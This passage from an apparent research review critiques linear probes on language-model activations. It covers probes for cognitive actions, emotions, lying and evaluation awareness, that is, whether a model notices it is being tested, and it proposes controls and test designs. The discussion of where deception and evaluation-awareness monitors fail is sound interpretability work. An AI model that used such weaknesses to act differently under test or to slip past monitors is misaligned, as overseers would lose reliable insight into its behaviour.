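Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, instead balanced the format of the prompts exactly. The probes were meant to detect whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was processing a test question or an ordinary user's request. Test questions are often multiple-choice, so a probe could learn to detect that format rather than the test itself. Devbunova therefore collected test questions and user requests both with and without the multiple-choice format. The table gives the percentage of prompts in each of the four groups that the probes labelled as tests.

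| Training data | Test questions, test format | Test questions, conversational | User requests, test format | User requests, conversational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format linked to the label | 98.8% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Both formats for both labels | 98.5% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |

The first probe classified prompts almost entirely by their format. The second corrected this, but its test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts. All of the conversational test questions came from a single data set, so the second probe might have learned to recognise the collections.

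Devbunova's experiment also shows how a second cue can make the first seem less influential than it is. When a language model rewrote the user requests in test format, it sometimes added the answers. The first probe labelled only 55–70% of these versions as tests, but 94–95% after Devbunova removed the answers.

Randomising the context has the advantage of also changing properties that nobody thought to list, whereas setting a cue against the label works only for a cue that the researcher has identified. On Gemma 4, for example, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests of individual cues, but only 0.171 with the shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other misleading cues probably remain. The model may be answering the follow-up question in character, so that a conspiracy theorist who has just called the Moon landing real seems to have lied.

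A probe can also fail the tests and still do well with the personas. On Gemma 4, a probe based on the single question "Are you a helpful AI?" scored 0.257 for likelihood and 0.001 for persona belief, but 0.916 with the shared persona. The three cues can therefore explain only some of the failures with personas.

Researchers can search for further cues in a classifier's mistakes. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a screening test for text classifiers that uses examples with a cue but without the label that usually goes with it. If the classifier predicts that label more often than it does when the cue is absent, it probably relies on the cue. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) concerns whitening, which does not require a list of cues. Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction, which reduces the influence of cues that cause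 large shifts. It may not remove those cues, just as a similar adjustment did not remove the academic cue in the earlier two-axis example.

### A proposed test for *analysing*

Chulo and Joshi report no test in which a cue points the wrong way. Vocabulary would be a good cue to test this way first, because their passages may name the action. The following design is a proposal.

The test needs passages that use the vocabulary of analysis without analysing anything, and passages that analyse something without that vocabulary. *False Sense of Security* (2025) shows why the first kind matters. It tested probes meant to detect malicious requests on harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, and found false-alarm rates of 40–80%.

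Research on emotions provides a model for the second kind. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) contains 192 short stories that convey an emotion without naming it, each paired with a neutral version of similar length and structure. In one story, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by 4%. A standard emotion classifier identified the right emotion in 5.2% of the emotional stories, compared with 82.5% of texts that used emotional words. But simple word scores could distinguish the two sets of stories, because words such as "death" and "withdrawal" were more common in the emotional ones.

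Probes can lose some accuracy when a text does not name the emotion it conveys. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) trained probes to distinguish eight emotions in texts that named them. On 96 stories that did not name the emotions, the probes had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the language model. Probes trained on the stories and tested on the texts with emotional words did better, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96. This suggests that passages without such words are more useful for training as well as for testing.

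For *analysing*, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Analytical vocabulary | No analytical vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing | To analyse what was wrong with my soup, I tasted each component separately. Only the cream was sour. | My soup tasted wrong, so I tried the stock, the beans and the cream on their own. Only the cream was sour. |
| Not analysing | My soup came with a printed analysis of every component. I threw it away and ate my lunch. | My soup tasted good, so I had a second bowl. Then I washed the pan. |

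The main test would use passages with analysing but none of its usual vocabulary as positives, and passages with the vocabulary but no analysing as negatives. A probe that detects analysing should score well above 0.5, and one that detects the vocabulary should score well below it. With 100 passages of each kind, a probe that responds to neither would score between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of such tests. Passages with both or neither would show whether the probe works when vocabulary and action agree.

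A researcher could choose the words by training a word-counting classifier on Chulo and Joshi's passages and seeing which words best separate *analysing* from the other actions. The same classifier should score far below 0.5 on the finished test. If it does not, the vocabulary does not point the wrong way. Each combination should also cover the twenty contexts equally and come from the same generator. People who have not seen the requests should check whether the narrator analyses anything, because a generator told to avoid the usual words may leave out the action too.

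The passages without analysing should not all differ from the positives in the same small way. Analysing can involve separating something into parts, examining each part and working out how they fit together. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* shows in its toy model that if edits change only some of the relevant features, a classifier can learn to ignore the others and may do worse than with no edited examples. If every edit removed only the separation into parts, a probe trained on the edited passages might ignore the other two signs of analysing.

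If the probe fails, a researcher could add all four kinds of passage to the training data. The test would then need new contexts and new words. For example, training passages could use "analyse" and "component" while test passages use "examine" and "factor", so that the probe could not score well just by learning to ignore two particular words.

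## What a good score does and does not show about a model's thinking

Suppose that randomisation had worked perfectly, so that no context, style or phrase went with any cognitive action in the training data. If a probe for *reconsidering* then gave a new passage a high score, this could mean three different things:

- The passage describes somebody reconsidering something.
- The language model represents this description in its activations.
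- The language model itself reconsiders something as it processes the passage.

Chulo and Joshi's training data can support at most the first two claims. Every passage is a finished story about a person, and its label records what the narrator is supposed to be doing, not what Gemma-3-4B did while processing the story. Gemma can represent a cook reconsidering a recipe without reconsidering anything itself. More varied contexts would not change this, because the labels would still describe the narrator.

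A model can perform a cognitive action without experiencing anything. *Reconsidering*, for example, could mean that the model has settled on an answer and then becomes less committed to it. The text doesn't always match what the model does. A model can write "Wait, let me reconsider" and then repeat its answer, or change 42 to 43 halfway through a sum without comment.

### What emotion probes detect

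The best evidence on this distinction comes from probes for emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who felt great after taking Tylenol and wanted more, and changed only the dose. In the later layers, the probe for *terrified* scored higher at 8,000 mg, a life-threatening amount, than at 1,000 mg. The user was equally cheerful in both versions, so the probe had detected something about the danger of the situation, not just the emotion in the words.

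Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion probes did not track any one character's lasting emotional state. The directions for the current speaker's emotion were very similar for the user and the AI assistant, and remained so when they renamed the two "Person 1" and "Person 2". A high score for *desperate* can therefore reflect a story character's desperation as easily as the assistant's.

Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to train a probe for emotions that a character has but may not show. They used five kinds of generated dialogue, including some in which the character hides the emotion and others in which the character talks about something unrelated. On held-out dialogues, the probe chose the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. Despite the varied training data and good held-out scores, the passages that scored highest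 in ordinary documents had little recognisable emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

### The suffix and the missing negatives

Chulo and Joshi's suffix, "The cognitive action being demonstrated here is", prompts Gemma to name the action next, so the probes may detect the word that Gemma is about to produce. Activations can carry information about upcoming text. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion scores at the colon after "Assistant", just before a reply begins, had a correlation of 0.87 with scores in the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message.

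Chulo and Joshi's scores peaked at layer 9 and were lower in the late layers. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, that the probes detect only the next word, because such probes should do best in the last layers. The suffix could still affect the middle layers, because it prompts Gemma to classify the passage. The probes may depend on a classification that Gemma makes only when prompted. If so, they would not work on text without the suffix.

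Two comparisons would help settle this. A researcher could rank the passages by the probability that Gemma gives to each action's name as the next word. If this ranking did as well as the probe, the probe would add nothing to these probabilities. The researcher could also train new probes with a neutral ending, such as "This is the end of the passage", and see how far the scores fell.

The choice of negatives causes a separate problem, since the probes never trained on text without a cognitive action. The baseline *m* in the earlier formula for activations cancels only because all the training passages share it. A bus timetable has a different baseline, *m*′, which changes its score by

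*w*·(*m*′ − *m*).

The training data does not limit the size or sign of this change. The probe for *remembering* might give high scores to every timetable or to none, regardless of its AUROC on stories.

### Whether emotional processing explains the better answers

Chulo and Joshi's conclusion about theory of mind depends on scores for this kind of unfamiliar text. The training passages are first-person stories without questions, whereas BigToM's stories are in the third person and each comes with a question and two possible answers.

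Their design does avoid part of the problem. They compared scores for the same stories with and without steering, so neither the wording nor the format can explain the difference by itself. But steering can change the probe scores directly. It adds a vector *v*, multiplied by a strength *α*, to the activation *h*. At a layer where this happens, the score becomes

*w*·(*h* + *αv*) + *b* = (*w*·*h* + *b*) + *α*(*w*·*v*).

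The last term is the same for every story because it depends on how far the steering vector points along the probe's direction, not on how Gemma processes the story. Chulo and Joshi derived their steering vectors for layers 14 to 30 and counted probe signals in layers 10 to 20. If they added the vectors in the layers they derived them for, some of the rise in *emotion perception* may come from this overlap.

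The overlap could still reflect information about emotions in the steering vector that helps Gemma to answer. But Chulo and Joshi claim that emotional processing "mediates" the improvement, meaning that steering changes emotional processing, which then improves the answers. They observed that steering changed both the probe signals and the answers, but a vector with two separate effects could also do this. To test for mediation, a researcher could remove the part of the vector that lies along the emotion probes' directions and steer with the rest. If accuracy rose just as much, the improvement would not depend on those directions.

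Much of the accuracy gain from steering could come from disturbing a systematic error instead of improving Gemma's understanding of beliefs. Steering corrected 217 of the 1,000 answers, but the number of correct answers rose by only 142, so about 75 correct answers must have become wrong. Gemma started at 32.5%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so random changes would also have raised its accuracy. If 292 answers, the number steering changed, had instead changed at random, about 197 would have become correct and 95 wrong, for an accuracy of 42.7%. The measured accuracy was higher, at 46.7%. Chulo and Joshi do not report whether they kept the stories used to derive the vectors out of the test.

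The mismatch between the abstract and the results section also affects other actions. The table gives the average change in the number of layers with a probe signal.

| Cognitive action | Abstract | Results section |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion perception | +2.23 | +1.73 |
| Emotion valuing | +2.20 | +0.85 |
| Questioning | −0.78 | −1.24 |
| Convergent thinking | −1.59 | −1.13 |

The two sets of figures agree in direction, but the figure for *emotion valuing* is more than twice as large in the abstract. Chulo and Joshi measured the signals at three points (at the question, after the right answer and after the wrong one), so the two sets may come from different points or averages. They do not explain the difference, and it remains in the version that Alon and colleagues published.

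The contrast between emotion and analysis is also less clear than the abstract suggests. *Hypothesis generation*, a creative action, rose by 1.63 layers, nearly as much as *emotion perception*. Creative actions as a group rose about as much as emotional ones. Two figure captions include *noticing* among the emotional actions that increased, but Chulo and Joshi's list of actions classes it as analytical.

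The results still support the weaker finding that steering that improved the answers also increased the signals from several probes with emotional names. Chulo and Joshi are more cautious in the body of the paper than in the title. They describe their aim as finding actions "correlated with" success, which is closer to what they measured. They make no claims about human cognition, leave open whether the model reproduces anything like its structure, and call for tests with larger models and other data.

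### Control tasks with random labels

Researchers use several standard checks on probes, each of which rules out a different explanation for a good score. One is that the probe has memorised its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these tags only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

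| Probe and activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo's first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The more complex probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task, but it was much better at memorising. This supports Chulo and Joshi's choice of linear probes. The last row comes from an untrained network that received ELMo's fixed word vectors. It did almost as well as the trained model, so most of the 97.2% required little information beyond which word was present.

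Later researchers questioned what a control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the control task is unlike real language because it always gives "love" the same tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy fell substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise.

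The simplest control, shuffling the labels, gives even less information when whole passages are labelled. Words recur between training and test data, but Chulo and Joshi's passages generally do not, so a probe trained on shuffled labels would have nothing useful to memorise and its AUROC on new passages would be about 0.5. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes trained on shuffled labels were right 49.8% to 50.2% of the time on a task with two equally common answers.

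A detector can have high selectivity because it has learned a misleading cue. The university detector from the opening example has an AUROC of 0.975 with the real labels and about 0.5 with shuffled ones, so its selectivity is about 0.475, yet it has learned nothing about analysing. This can happen because shuffling breaks the label's link to every misleading cue as well as to the action. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore makes too strong a claim when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property.

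A better control keeps the suspected cue and removes only the action. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this approach for probes on language models' written reasoning. Some positions in the reasoning had higher success rates than others, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

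For cognitive actions, a researcher could shuffle the labels among passages with the same context. The university detector would still score 0.975 on the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would fall to zero. This control works only for cues the researcher has recorded, such as the context.

### Text-only baselines and random directions

A text-only baseline tests whether the activations add anything beyond the words. If a classifier that counts words does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence of a deeper representation. Such baselines can be strong. Barenholtz's word-vector classifier separated emotions in stories that never named them, and Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a simple model of word meanings would find a similar arrangement of emotions in their own stories.

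A probe that beats a word-counting baseline may still detect only what the passage describes. Unlike the word counter, the probe draws on a language model that can follow a plot, recognise irony and work out who "she" is. A higher score is therefore evidence that the model represents the action described, but not that it performs that action itself.

Comparing a probe with random directions tests whether almost any direction would separate the two groups. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used this check when studying whether the activations of six open models distinguish tests from ordinary use. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts, in which the same task came once from a real user and once from an evaluator. On new prompts, every model had at least one layer where the probe's AUROC was above 0.7, and random directions did worse.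 They conclude that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness.

The check does not support such a specific conclusion. The new ordinary-use prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, while the test prompts came from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that these sources differ in topic, style and length. A direction that detected only length could also beat random directions, because a random direction rarely aligns with the direction for any particular property. In a space of 2,500 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two such directions is typically about 0.02.

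Heidari and colleagues reply that the prompts in each training pair match in style and content, so the probe is unlikely to rely on such differences. This is a reasonable defence of the training data, but it does not fully explain the test scores. The word "evaluator" may shift activations in a direction that also reflects formality or length, and 16 pairs are too few to average out every accidental difference. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so something other than the intended distinction probably affected the scores there. A stronger test would use the same format for test prompts and ordinary requests, as Devbunova did.

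### Testing whether the model uses the information

None of these checks shows whether the model uses the information. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes the problem as one of correlation, since a probe can find information that plays no part in the model's output. He cites an experiment by Elazar and colleagues, who removed information such as parts of speech from activations and measured how much worse the model did at its main task. Removing some information that probes could detect very accurately had little effect.

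Researchers can also add a direction rather than remove it. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities and rated each activity from those choices, as in chess. Adding the *blissful* direction while Claude processed an activity raised its rating by an average of 212 points, and adding the *hostile* direction lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect correlated at 0.85 with how closely the probe had tracked Claude's preferences before any steering. This is good evidence that the directions affect behaviour. Chulo and Joshi report no such experiment with their probes' directions, because their steering vectors came from answers to belief questions.

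Steering a model with a direction shows what effects the direction can have, but not whether it normally has them. Heidari and colleagues had another language model rate, from 0 to 3, how clearly each response showed awareness of being in a test. In three of the four models they steered, steering towards the evaluation side raised the average rating, with the largest increase in each model between 0.2 and 1.5 points. Without steering, however, the probe's scores barely predicted the ratings. In four of the six models, the strongest correlation at any layer was below the best result for random directions.

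*Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a model needs the information about an action that a probe detects. If *reconsidering* shifts activations along two axes and the probe uses only one, the model can still use the other after a researcher removes the first, so its behaviour may not change. The researcher should therefore keep training new probes and removing the directions they find until new probes fail. Only then is unchanged behaviour good evidence that the model does not need linearly readable information about the action.

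Even successful interventions may not show that a model performs the operation a probe is named after. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) accepts that Claude's emotion representations affect its output, but argues that emotions in animals do much more, such as reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation. Similarly, adding the *analysing* direction might make Gemma use more analytical language without making it any better at breaking down a problem.

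### When prediction is enough

A probe can be useful without any of this evidence. A teacher who wants to know how often students question an assumption in their essays needs a classifier that finds the right passages, whether or not the language model questions anything as it processes them. The same is true of a safety monitor that looks for dangerous requests, such as the cyberattack probes for Gemini. A probe also needs little extra computation if the model already has to process the text.

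This defence is sound, but it requires good predictions on the text that people will monitor. AUROC is not enough to establish this, because it does not account for how rare the action is. Suppose that a probe finds 90% of passages with *reconsidering* and raises false alarms on 5% of the others. If 1% of passages contain the action, only about 15% of the probe's alarms will be correct. For Chulo and Joshi's probes, the false-alarm rate on ordinary text is unknown. A text-only classifier might also detect the action just as well.

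The defence does not apply to claims about how a model works. Chulo and Joshi used their probes to explain why Gemma's answers improved, and that explanation depends on what the probes detect. The defence also does not apply to a monitor for reasoning that a model leaves out of its text, unless somebody has tested the monitor on such cases.

### A test plan for cognitive-action probes

The plan proposed here begins with a variant of the comparison suggested earlier, to test whether random contexts improve the probes at all. One generator would write two training sets of equal size, such as 700 passages per action. For the randomised set, each request would name one of 16 contexts at random. For the unrandomised set, the requests would name no context, so the generator would choose its usual ones. The researcher would keep another four contexts for testing only and replace any training passage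 that used one of them. Running this five times, with four different test contexts each time, would cover all twenty.

If the probes trained on random contexts did better on the held-out contexts, that would be the first direct evidence that the method works for cognitive actions. The researcher should report a separate score for each context. With 400 positives and 400 negatives, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.03.

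A second generator, preferably from another company, would then write its own passages for the same actions and contexts. People who had not seen the requests would check the labels. Training a probe on each generator's passages and testing it on both sets would show how much its score depends on patterns specific to one generator's writing. Both generators should also write passages without cognitive actions, so the researcher can measure false alarms. The probe should have to beat a word-counting classifier and Gemma's own choice of action name, with and without the suffix.

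Testing whether a probe detects what the model does requires cases in which the text stays the same while the model's behaviour changes. The student project *intentional control of internal states in gemma 3 27b* created such cases by having the model repeat an unrelated sentence after an instruction either to think about a concept or not to think about it. The model's activations represented the concept more strongly after the instruction to think about it, although both instructions named the concept. A similar test could have Gemma copy a sentence while reconsidering an earlier answer. A probe might still detect the instruction instead of the reconsidering, as Kumar's deception probes may have done.

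The model's own reasoning avoids that problem, because nobody has to tell the model to reconsider. Gemma would solve problems step by step, and the researcher would interrupt it after each sentence and measure the probability it gives to each possible answer. A lasting fall in the probability of an answer that Gemma had strongly favoured would count as reconsidering. This gives four kinds of case:

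| | Favoured answer loses support | Favoured answer keeps its support |
|---|---|---|
| Text mentions reconsidering | Described and performed | Described only |
| Text does not mention it | Performed only | Neither |

The most useful comparison would treat the "performed only" cases as positives and the "described only" cases as negatives. A probe should score above 0.5 if it detects what Gemma does, and below 0.5 if it detects what the text describes. The two groups should come from similar positions in the reasoning, since changes of mind may be more common late in a solution. Some silent changes will come from new calculations rather than second thoughts, so people should also check a sample of them.

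If the probe passes, the researcher could add its direction to Gemma's activations during new problems and count how often Gemma abandons an answer it had favoured. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how many of these changes come from disturbing the model. The researcher should count changes to right and wrong answers separately, because a vector that merely makes Gemma less certain would also make it abandon more answers.
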